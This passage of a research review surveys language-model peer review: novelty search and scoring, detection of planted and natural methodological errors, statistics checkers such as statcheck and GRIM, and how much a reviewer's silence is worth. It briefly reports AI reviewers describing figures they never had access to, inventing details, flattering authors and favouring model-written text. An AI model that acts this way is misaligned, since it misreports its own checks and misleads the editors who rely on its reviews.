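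The researchers have run OpenNovelty on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and published the reports. They say a preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related papers the authors overlooked. They have not yet made the measurements that would give $r$, but they plan to build a benchmark from precedents that human reviewers cited, compare several search engines on it, test the refutation verdicts against experts' judgements, and measure agreement with reviewers' novelty scores.

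*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) handles an empty search result more cautiously. The system searches a fixed local collection, and under its instructions, sparse results or a missing refutation are not sufficient evidence of novelty. Its agents also output confidence labels, which Tian and Liang say are not calibrated probabilities.

### How PRISM checks what reviewers say about novelty

PRISM, the comparison of review systems by Phan and colleagues, applies a similar search to the review instead of the paper. A model first extracts every claim about novelty from the review, along with the paper's task and contributions. PRISM then searches the database Semantic Scholar for earlier papers, and a model compares each claim with the title and abstract of each one, giving a score from −2 (contradicted) to +2 (fully supported). PRISM averages each claim's scores over three papers, weighted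 by relevance, and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging limits the effect of one spurious match, but it is a poor way to score novelty because one precedent is enough to refute a claim that something is new. Suppose a reviewer calls a method new, and the search finds three equally relevant papers. Two support the claim and score +2 each, but the third describes the same method and scores −2. The average is 0.67, which is still 0.67 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so the false claim gets a fairly high score.

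A poor search also makes praise look well founded. For both human and automated reviewers, claims that a paper was novel received stronger support than claims that it was not. Phan and colleagues explain that praise counts as supported whenever the search finds nothing close, while a criticism counts only if the search finds a specific earlier paper. SEA, the system with the best novelty score, endorsed novelty in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% for human reviewers, so some of its lead may come from agreeing with authors. The scores are also noisy, since the model that assigned them agreed with experts at a kappa of only 0.33.

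### NovBench

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write about novelty as human reviewers do. It used 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. For each paper, one model extracted the paper's claims of novelty from the introduction, and another extracted the reviewers' comments on novelty. The 19 tested models then read the claims and wrote their own positive, neutral and negative comments.

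Coverage is the share of the human reviewers' points that have a close match in the model's comments. A version of SEA scored highest, at 0.27, while GPT-4o reached at most 0.24 and GPT-5 0.18. A low score does not prove that a model's comments are wrong, because human reviewers also differ among themselves, and the study does not report coverage of one human's points by another's.

The other measures reveal less about judgement. "Correctness" compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments, so a model that praises and criticises the wrong things can still get a perfect score. "Relevance" measures how closely the comments follow the introduction. GPT-4o scored 3.70 out of 5 and the human reviewers scored 2.79, because humans bring in outside knowledge instead of restating the paper. "Clarity" rewards keywords from the introduction, sentence length and fluency.

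Wu and colleagues also describe how the comments fail. GPT-4o and SEA-S exaggerated contributions, made forced criticisms and added details that were not in the source. GPT-4o made fewer negative comments than humans, while SEA-S made more. Giving models retrieved literature made their comments less relevant in most cases, possibly because it distracted them from the paper. Some models trained on reviews did not follow the instructions at all.

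The basic form of the test gives the model no earlier papers, so it cannot show whether the model would find a precedent. The test also covers mostly accepted papers, and probably few of those have an obvious precedent.

### Agreement with human novelty scores

A better test gives the model the earlier work. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) turns ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023 into 1,381 short research ideas. Each idea comes with abstracts of papers cited in the submission, and has a novelty level from 1 to 5 calculated from the reviewers' scores. Seven models had to choose a level for each idea and justify it.

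GPT-5 gave good justifications, which mentioned about 90% of the known elements and 86% of the new elements in the reviewers' reasoning. However, the novelty levels it assigned were poor. None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas at level 1, "not novel", and they mostly answered 3 or 4.

The average error was around one level, which looks poor compared with the error of a program that always answers 3. The same comparison is possible for NoveltyScope, which Tian and Liang tested on 50 papers from this benchmark, ten at each level.

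| Test set | System | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 277 ideas | Always 3 | 0.86 |
| 277 ideas | GPT-5 | 0.93 |
| 50 papers | Always 3 | 1.20 |
| 50 papers | NoveltyScope, Gemini, single model | 1.48 |
| 50 papers | NoveltyScope, Gemini, four roles | 1.26 |
| 50 papers | NoveltyScope, Qwen3, single model | 1.22 |
| 50 papers | NoveltyScope, Qwen3, four roles | 1.16 |

Only one of these systems beats a program that always gives the same answer, and its lead of 0.04 is too small to be meaningful with 50 papers. GPT-5 chooses the exact level more evenly across the scale than that program does, but an editor could not rely on either.

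*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same habit in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Schopf and colleagues then had openly available models reason about each idea, and trained a simple classifier to predict the idea's novelty level from the model's internal activations at the end of that reasoning. The classifier's F1 score was on average 22% higher than that of the best alternative method, though its best score was still only 25 out of 100. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models hold a more accurate judgement than the one they state. The classifier also learned how reviewers use the scale from 1,104 labelled ideas, which could account for some of the gain. However, models fine-tuned on the benchmark did worse than the classifier.

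Human novelty scores are a doubtful standard. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers all gave novelty scores within one point of each other, which excluded 45% of the 6,410 submissions. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed that novelty was very high or very low. ICLR accepted nearly all of the first group and rejected nearly all of the second, so the scores hardly separate novelty from general quality.

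One system in Liu and Zhai's study, RAG-Novelty, had a high rank correlation (0.69) with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When they replaced the earlier work it had retrieved with work retrieved for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, it disappeared. The system's scores apparently depended on how good the abstract sounded, and measuring agreement with reviewers could not reveal this.

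*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement with human reviewers. Its pipeline uses GPT-4.1 to compare a submission with 20 related papers. On 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, the pipeline's conclusion about novelty matched a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers matched each other 62.8% of the time. With a naive prompt, agreement was only 24.7%.

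That does not make the pipeline a better judge than a human. The researchers designed the prompt after studying reviews of the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 also rewrote the human assessments and decided whether they matched. Afzal and colleagues point out that a report covering every aspect of novelty can partly agree with two reviewers who contradict each other. The pipeline was more positive than the reviewer in 16.3% of comparisons and more negative in 3.0%, whereas human reviewers differed from each other more often in the negative direction.

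Models seem to rate text written by other models particularly generously. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. Model judges rated the models' questions higher, while experts in the field preferred the papers' questions and found many of the models' questions narrow. The scoring somewhat favoured the models, because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from a paper.

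The results also depend on what the judge is asked to look for. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the original authors confirmed these cases. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly. A reviewer asked only to rate how original each document seemed might well have passed all 50.

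### How often the search finds the precedent

Direct measurements of retrieval are scarce. *QuantumNovelty* (2026), which presents a reviewing system for quantum research, reports a test of the system's search on three topics, each with a well-known founding paper. The search covered three databases and returned 40 papers per topic, but found the founding paper for only one topic. Three trials are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, though a search that can miss a well-known paper will probably miss obscure ones as well. The developers call the system's novelty verdicts only indicative until the search improves.

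Afzal and colleagues tested how much their search depends on each submission's bibliography. For 100 submissions, they compared the ten papers that the full pipeline ranked highest with the ten from a keyword search that ignored the submission's citations. Only 32% were the same. This suggests that the pipeline depends heavily on authors citing the right work, and an author who does not know of a precedent, or hides it, will not cite it. The overlap does not measure recall, since nobody knows which papers were true precedents.

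Recognition, the last step, works much better. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 95 papers posted after March 2026, too new for the models to have seen in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data end in January 2026, rewrite each paper as four research proposals, each disguising the original more thoroughly than the last. They gave the novelty checks each of the 380 proposals with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. To measure false alarms, they used 400 generated ideas that had no precedent in their pool and that later papers partly carried out.

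Their own system, ClaimNov, caught 367 of the 380 disguised papers and wrongly rejected 1.5% of the 400 ideas. A simplified check in the style of OpenNovelty caught 379 but wrongly rejected 11.5%. At these rates, if 80% of submissions are novel, about 94% of ClaimNov's rejections would be right, compared with 68% of the simplified check's. An editor should therefore read the alleged precedent before accepting a refutation.

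The catch rates apply only when the precedent is already in a small pool of papers. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of being novel. If the pool always contained any precedent, a pass from ClaimNov would raise that chance to 97%. If the search found the precedent only half the time, a pass would raise it to just 66%. Better recognition would help little, because the model is never shown the papers that the search misses.

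Precedents are also harder to recognise when they are spread over several papers. Liu and Zhai took claims from a paper, planted paraphrases of them in different earlier papers, and checked whether the paper's novelty score fell, as it should. Two measures based on text similarity detected whole copies almost perfectly. When a quarter of the claims were planted, the score fell for only 66% of papers with one measure and 53% with the other, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

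Judging each contribution separately can at least keep a paper from failing because of one old idea. Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 novel proposals. ClaimNov, which judges contributions separately, still passed 91 of them, while the strongest existing check passed 76.

### Whether the difference matters

Calling a paper "novel" can mean that nobody has done the same work before, or that it differs from earlier work in an important way. ICLR's 2022 and 2023 review forms combined these two judgements in scores for "novelty and significance", and as a result the benchmark by Schopf and Färber combines them too.

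Afzal and colleagues give an example of each kind of disagreement. Reviewers of a paper on protein design disagreed about whether its technique was new because only some of them knew of earlier work on it, and a citation to that work settles the question. On another paper, half the reviewers looked at the method and the rest at its application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. They could have agreed on every fact about earlier work and still disagreed about whether a familiar method in a new setting deserves publication.

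A probability makes sense for whether a precedent exists, because one either does or doesn't. Whether the difference from earlier work is important is a value judgement, so no outcome can confirm or refute "80% likely to be important". A model could instead predict what share of specialists would consider the difference important, and researchers could compare that prediction with a survey. An editor could respond to a predicted split among specialists by seeking several opinions, and to doubt about a precedent by arranging a better search.

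*ScholarPeer* (2026), another automated reviewer, partly does this. Its prompts instruct the model to judge first whether a contribution is new, incremental or already known, and then to assess its significance as a separate step. They also set a cutoff date so that the search does not count later papers as precedents.

### What an honest novelty report would list

When a search finds no matching prior work, the report should claim no more than the search supports. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) prescribes a sentence for this case that begins "Based on the available prior-work evidence". That is better than "this is novel", but the reader still needs to know what the evidence was. The table shows what a report could say about a hypothetical paper on compressing medical images.

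| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim checked | The first method to adjust compression to the type of tissue |
| Sources searched | Semantic Scholar and arXiv, titles and abstracts, 12 queries |
| Date of search | 3 December 2026, for work published before the submission date |
| Closest papers | Three papers, each with a quotation and the main difference |
| Not searched | Patents, theses, work in other languages, and methods described only in the full text |
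| Recall in tests | The same search found 60% of known precedents |

Many systems search only abstracts, so the list of gaps should include the full text. NoveltyScope, for example, searches abstracts and then reads the full text of the papers it retrieves, so it can miss a paper whose overlap appears only in the methods section.

With the recall figure and even prior odds, the formula gives a 71% chance that the claim is true. This is probably too high, because the known precedents used to measure recall are ones that somebody has already found. If nobody has measured the recall, it could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%, which puts the chance of novelty between 59% and 91%. The report should then give that range or no number at all.

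## Methods: finding design flaws and noticing what is missing

A reviewer's lack of objections to a paper's methods is only as informative as the reviewer's recall, which is the share of real flaws the reviewer finds. The same is true of a literature search that finds nothing. A methodological concern is a doubt about whether a study's design can support its conclusion. For example, the groups in a study may differ in something besides the treatment (confounding), the study may lack a comparison that would rule out another explanation (a missing control), or the authors may have compared their method with a badly tuned rival (an unfair baseline).

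Suppose a hospital reports in a paper that 82 of 100 patients recovered on a new tablet and 58 of 100 on the old injection, and concludes that the tablet works better. The paper does not mention that doctors mostly gave the tablet to patients with mild illness.

| Patients | Recovered on the tablet | Recovered on the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
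| All | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Among equally ill patients, the two treatments did equally well. The whole 24-point difference arose because the doctors gave the injection to sicker patients. Every number in the paper is correct and no sentence contradicts another, so a reviewer can find the problem only by asking how the doctors chose each patient's treatment.

The concern is justified if the paper cannot rule out this explanation, even if a later trial shows that the tablet is better. For calibration, the outcome $y_i$ should therefore record whether the design supports the conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true.

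To suspect confounding here, a reviewer has to know how doctors in this specialty usually choose between a tablet and an injection. Papers often leave out this kind of knowledge because their intended readers already have it. Cell biologists, for example, know that the solvent carrying a drug can affect cells by itself, so they expect a control group that gets only the solvent. A paper without that group won't explain why it matters. An apparent flaw can also be acceptable under a field's conventions. The scientists in the Nature-family study complained most often that a model had objected to something normal in the field.

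A model may therefore be certain that a paper describes no solvent control, but much less sure that the field requires one. If the model stated these two judgements separately, an editor would know which one to take to a specialist.

### Errors that undermine a main claim

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find errors that invalidate a paper's main claims. They took 623 papers from ICML 2025 and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, list each paper's claims and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. To keep only hard errors, they discarded those that the model that wrote them judged too easy. They then gave the same model the altered paper and discarded the errors it could find. 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. After removing files that would not compile and keeping at most one error per paper from each model, they had 713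 altered papers.

Five models read the altered papers and listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, most important first. The table shows how often these passages included the planted error.

| Model | First passage | First three | All, up to ten | Average number listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
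| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

The order of the list is a rough signal of confidence. If GPT-5 had listed its passages in random order, the error would have come first in about 39.1/8.5 = 4.6% of papers. It came first in 9.0%, but an editor who read only the first passage would still miss most of the errors GPT-5 found. Gemini's order was barely better than random, with the error first in 6.6% of papers against an expected 5.2%. This comparison may understate how accurately the models judged likelihood, because they also ranked passages by importance, and a real error in the original paper could rightly have come first.

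GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors, but the researchers had already removed the easy ones, so this is not the share of serious errors it would find in real papers. It found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own, although it had missed all of its own once during the filtering. The 30.9% is partly due to more lenient scoring in the main test. Even so, if a model misses an error once, that is weak evidence that it cannot find it.

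Human annotators considered 110 of 118 sampled errors valid, and the automatic scoring agreed with them in 246 of 253 cases. The benchmark is therefore a fairly reliable measure of detection, but it does not show whether the other passages on the lists pointed to real faults.

### Contradictions within a paper

FLAWS asked the models to look for errors. *Beyond Imitation* tested whether reviewing systems mention errors when writing an ordinary review, which is closer to how an editor would use such systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro mapped each of 257 conference papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods, with links showing what supports what. The researchers then altered one point at each distance from the main claims so that it contradicted the rest of the paper, producing 1,164 altered copies.

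The researchers' own system, MLR, outlines the paper, rereads it to take detailed notes, and then writes a review. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of them mentioned it. MLR found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Some of this lead came from its underlying Claude model, since one of the older systems also improved considerably when the researchers put the same model into it.

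Systems reported contradictions less often when the altered point was further from the main claims. They may have missed these minor contradictions, or detected them and left them out as unimportant. Leaving them out would be sensible in a short review, but the editor cannot tell which happened.

Contradictions are relatively easy to find for a reviewer that has only the text, because both conflicting statements are in it. The hospital paper contains no such conflict. The contradictions may also have been easier to spot than natural mistakes, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

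MLR did much worse on real mistakes. The researchers ran it on papers withdrawn from arXiv and compared its reviews with the authors' reasons for withdrawal. The reviews named the same error in 16% of cases and raised a similar problem in 26%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning, and some of the authors' explanations were vague. The drop from 70% therefore partly reflects the change of subject and scoring, but it is large enough to make rates from planted errors look optimistic.

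### Newer models and familiar errors

Detection rates have risen quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) catalogues research errors and measures how many of them automated checkers find in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the test with one error per paper. The researchers measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm figure for Codex 5.6 Sol.

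Models have done similarly well on clinical trials. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 15 models on two sets of manuscripts. The first came from an earlier study in which 607 human reviewers had looked for methodological errors. The second had the same 14 types of error but consisted of randomised trials published in 2026, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, and the human reviewers about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 94% and GPT-6 Luna at 86%. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, which left them less room to favour their own family than an open comparison would have.

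Human reviewers can do even worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw.

These results differ greatly from the 39.1% in FLAWS, but the age of the models is not the only difference between the tests. Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a strong model had already missed. The rules for a sound clinical trial are also unusually well documented, so a model can learn them from textbooks and guidelines and needs less unwritten knowledge than it would in other subfields. The 99% rate on 14 known types of error shows that current models can apply such rules reliably, but not how they would handle the missing solvent control in a field whose rules nobody has written down.

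Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is strong at spotting errors but objects that the clinical trial test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. This is a fair objection to using the test to rank reviewers, but it matters less to an editor who only wants to know whether a model would notice one of those 14 errors.

### Harsh verdicts on published papers

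Language models can miss real flaws and still recommend major revision or rejection for good papers. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles under a blinded protocol. The articles were published in 2026 in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%), but the rate for a single model ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

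The average of 75.6% describes none of the models well, because three of them recommended major changes in nearly every review and the fourth did so in few. The mildest model gave 35 harsh verdicts and the harshest gave 200. The other two gave 370 between them, or 92.5% of their reviews.

Hamroun concludes that the models have low specificity, meaning they fail to pass sound papers. That conclusion holds only if the articles were sound, and publication is weak evidence that they were. Editors accept papers with known weaknesses when the result seems important enough, and reviewers overlook flaws, so an article in *Nature* may well deserve another major revision.

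The disagreement between the models is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the journals being right. Suppose 60% of the articles deserved major revision. The harshest model would then be wrong about the other 40%, and the mildest would be wrong about at least 42.5%, since it asked for major revision of only 17.5%. Assuming a different share would reduce one model's minimum error but increase the other's, so whatever the true share, at least one of the two gave the wrong verdict on 41% of the articles or more.

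If there is no right answer and the models simply apply different standards, an editor can learn from the verdict which model wrote the review, but very little about the paper. The verdict from the model that always asked for major revision contains no information about the paper.

There is also some direct evidence that models call sound articles faulty. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three openly available models the full texts of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. All three reported "clear errors" in most articles. Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B in over 90% of articles in six of the journals. As in Hamroun's test, the choice of model mattered much more than the journal. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, and even those were too complex to settle. The models tested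 are weaker than the current leading ones, and "clear errors" is a stronger accusation than "major revision", but the result supports Hamroun's suspicion that much of the harshness is habit.

Hamroun's conclusion about missed flaws is better supported, because the experimenter knew each flaw was there. Although an article's other weaknesses may justify a harsh verdict, they don't justify leaving the planted flaw out of the review.

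### Seven errors that every system missed

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers, shows most clearly what systems overlook. Its errors come from a list of 62 types, including problems with statistics, measurement, causal inference and generalisation. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 came last with 30.

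All 11 systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times had found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems, which missed different things. This is more encouraging than the evidence that models share many of their mistakes, but the systems produced 3,641 findings in total, or 364 per paper, before removing duplicates. Someone would have to read them all to benefit from the 93.

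GPT-5.5 produced 512 findings, and roughly 440 of them did not match a planted error. Some of these probably identify real weaknesses in the original papers and others may be wrong, but the test did not measure false positives. Systems that produced more findings generally caught more planted errors, which is expected if they differ partly in how readily they object.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, the experimenter deleted a paper's statement on preregistration (recording research plans before collecting data) and its assurance that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without this text, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked.

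Missing information is hard to notice from the text alone. A wrong number or a reversed claim conflicts with other parts of the text, but what remains after a deletion may be perfectly consistent. A language model computes its output from the tokens it receives, and a deleted sentence leaves none. To detect the gap, the model has to compare the paper with its own expectation of what such a paper should contain. It must also distinguish the omissions that matter from the countless things a paper has no need to include.

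The psychology study compares its result with AbsenceBench, a test in which models receive an original document and an edited copy and have to identify what is missing from the copy. Models do badly at this even when they have both versions, and a reviewer has only the equivalent of the edited copy.

Even when a model detects a gap, its scores may not reflect how serious the gap is. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) replaced methodological details with vague descriptions. The model sometimes lowered the presentation score but not the soundness score, as if the problem were unclear writing, even though the missing details made it impossible to judge whether the work was sound.

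An omission can also mean either that the authors did something and didn't report it or that they didn't do it. In the psychology paper, a reviewer could be nearly certain that the disclosure was missing and still have no idea whether the authors had hidden any measures. The right response is to ask the authors, and a model that instead accused them of hiding measures would be overconfident.

### How a checklist could help

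Reporting checklists supply the expectations that a model lacks. CONSORT, the best-known example, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how patients were assigned to groups and how many dropped out. With such a list, a reviewing system can check one item at a time instead of having to work out what might be missing. For each item, it can search the paper and its supplements for the relevant passage, and either quote the passage or report that it found none. A program can then check that each quotation appears in the text. For the psychology paper, the item would be whether the authors state that they report all measures, manipulations and exclusions.

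A checklist should help most with omissions that general reviews overlook, but it does not guarantee that a model will notice them. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found that models were good at recognising items that a trial had reported well, but could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. Overall accuracy can be high despite this weakness when a paper reports most items, so tests should report results for missing items separately. Newer models may do better on those items.

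A checklist also covers reporting more than design. If the hospital paper doesn't say how patients were assigned to treatments, the item on assignment catches the omission. If the authors then add "Doctors chose the treatment", the paper passes that item, but the confounding is as bad as before. The system also has to check whether this way of assigning patients can support the conclusion, which requires the same knowledge of the field that any other reviewer would need.

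### What silence is worth

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 30% chance that a paper has a particular serious flaw, and an automated reviewer doesn't mention it. How far this should reassure the editor depends on the chance $d$ that the reviewer raises the flaw when it is present and the chance $f$ that it raises the same objection when the flaw is absent. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of a flaw after silence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

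The table applies this to the rates in this section, on the generous assumption that the reviewer never raises the objection wrongly ($f = 0$).

| Reviewer and test | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews, machine learning conference | 1% | 29.7% |
| Weakest model, Hamroun's planted flaws | 17% | 26% |
| Human reviewers, clinical trials | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-5, FLAWS | 39% | 21% |
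| Best model, Hamroun's planted flaws | 60.5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, psychology papers | 71% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, clinical trials | 99% | 0.4% |

The tests differ too much in difficulty for us to rank the reviewers from the table. The table does show that a review reporting no flaw is weak evidence that there is none, unless the reviewer's detection rate is high. At a detection rate of 39%, such a review lowers the editor's estimate of the chance of a flaw by only nine percentage points.

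False positives also affect how much evidence a reviewer's silence provides. If GPT-5.5 made the same objection to half of the papers that did not have the flaw, its silence would lower the chance of a flaw from 30% to 20% instead of 11%. If a reviewer objects equally often whether or not the flaw is present, its silence provides no evidence about the flaw. A study that reports only how many planted errors a system found therefore cannot fully establish how much evidence the system's silence provides.

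The rate also has to fit the kind of flaw and the reviewer. If Opus 5.5 finds none of the 14 familiar errors in a clinical trial, an editor can reasonably be reassured. But if 11 systems all fail to mention a missing disclosure like the one in the psychology paper, the editor's estimate should hardly change. With some reviewers, a review that finds no errors is almost no reassurance about any kind of flaw. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, two small openly available systems tuned on machine learning papers caught less than 3% of the planted errors even in that field.

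Detection rates measured on planted errors may also be too high for natural ones. If MLR detects 70% of serious errors, as it did with contradictions in main claims, a review that reports none lowers the chance of one from 30% to 11%. If it detects only 26%, as it did on withdrawn papers, the chance falls only to 24%. An editor who doesn't know which rate applies would be safer to assume the lower one.

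## Statistics, calculations and citations: checks that can be run

A reviewer can settle some objections with a calculation or a look at the cited source, without knowing a field's unwritten rules. A reviewer who thinks a study needed another control group is giving the editor an opinion, but one who suspects a wrong p-value can recompute it and include the result in the review, and the editor can repeat the calculation in a minute. The check may still have used the wrong numbers or relied on assumptions that don't hold for this paper.

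### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Psychologists usually report it beside the numbers that determine it, as in "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Here 2.0 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called statcheck, which converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association format. It then recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom and compares it with the printed one.

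In this example, statcheck accepts "p < .05" even though the recomputed p-value is .055. Any test statistic between 1.95 and 2.05 rounds to 2.0, which gives possible p-values from .0613 down to .0498, and some of these are below .05.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles and extracted 258,105 results. About 9.7% of the p-values did not match their test statistics, and for 1.4% the mismatch changed whether the result counted as significant. Half of the articles with extracted results had at least one mismatch. A mismatch shows that one of the numbers is wrong, but not which one. In "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001", for example, the p-value may be correct and 1.203 a typing error for 12.03.

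Statcheck also flags results that are correct. It assumes that tests are two-tailed unless the article mentions one-tailed tests, and it does not recognise p-values adjusted for multiple testing. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, it flagged 56 results. Eleven of these read "p = .000", which the hand-checkers had accepted, and another 11 came from adjustments for multiple testing. Judged by the hand checks, about 39% of the flags were therefore false, although the program had computed every p-value correctly. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* reports looking up every flag in the papers for this reason, and adds that statcheck can misread numbers written with a decimal comma.

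statcheck found only 67.5% of the results that the hand-checkers had extracted. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings and found many ordinary formats that it skips, such as a semicolon before the p-value or an effect size in the middle. It leaves these results out of its output without a warning. A report with no flags may therefore mean that the program read nothing, and an editor needs to know how many results it checked.

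Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors seems too harsh. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares two journals that adopted the program with two that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Mismatches fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it, although those journals may also have become stricter in other ways.

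### Testing whether a mean is possible

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) checks averages in a similar way. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers are whole numbers, so their total is too. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can give 5.19.

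In general, a mean $M$ reported to two decimal places for $N$ people is possible only if some whole number $S$ satisfies

$$N(M - 0.005) \le S < N(M + 0.005)$$

With $N$ people, only about $N$ of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test catches a random mistake with a probability of about $1 - N/100$. That is 72% for 28 people, 25% for 75 and zero for 100 or more.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles. They could test 71, and 36 of these contained at least one mean that seemed impossible. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles. Nine authors supplied data or enough detail to check, and all nine articles had reporting errors. Often the error was in the sample size rather than the mean. In one of the nine, Brown and Heathers had also mistaken some averages of several questions for single answers.

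*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five conditions for using GRIM. The data must be whole numbers, the mean must be a direct average of them, and the checker must know the sample size, the number of decimal places and the rounding rule. In one published dispute, a critic found impossible means in experiments on whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. The commentary recommends conditional wording, for example that a mean is inconsistent *if* the scores are whole numbers and the sample size is correct.

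Most of GRIM's flags can be false even when its assumption, that each mean is an average of single answers, holds for 90% of the means. For example, a checker might apply GRIM to 1,000 means, each from 28 people, where 5% of the means are wrong and 100 are really averages of three questions. Among the 900 ordinary means, GRIM would flag about 32 of the 45 wrong ones. Among the other 100, it would flag about 4 wrong means and 63 correct ones, because two thirds of the possible averages of three questions look impossible for one question. Nearly two thirds of all flags would be false, even though the checker's arithmetic is correct. A reviewer could avoid most of these false flags by first finding the passage in the paper that explains the scoring.

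### Where calculation stops

A p-value can match its test statistic even if the test was the wrong one. Suppose researchers measure both eyes of 30 patients and analyse them as 60 independent observations. The reported numbers are consistent, so statcheck flags no error. But a patient's two eyes tend to be alike, so the data contain less information than 60 independent observations would, and the p-value is probably too small. Similarly, Böschen notes that if authors should have corrected for multiple tests and did not, the program still marks their uncorrected results as consistent. Whether 30 patients are enough also takes judgement, because it depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A reviewer should therefore report that the p-value follows from the test statistic, and give a separate probability that the statistics are correct.

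Language models that only read a paper are unreliable even at mechanical checks. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tested models on 145 planted errors, some of which called a result "significant" despite a p-value such as 0.08. Reading only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of these and Qwen2.5-VL caught 28%. When a number in the abstract or introduction contradicted the results, they caught 36% and 1% respectively. An instruction to cross-check the numbers raised overall detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them. A review's claim to have checked something is therefore poor evidence that the check took place, and a system should attach the calculation or quotation.

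### How Skepthical runs its checks

Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewing system, Skepthical, that does this for many of its objections. Its four modules work on the paper in parallel.

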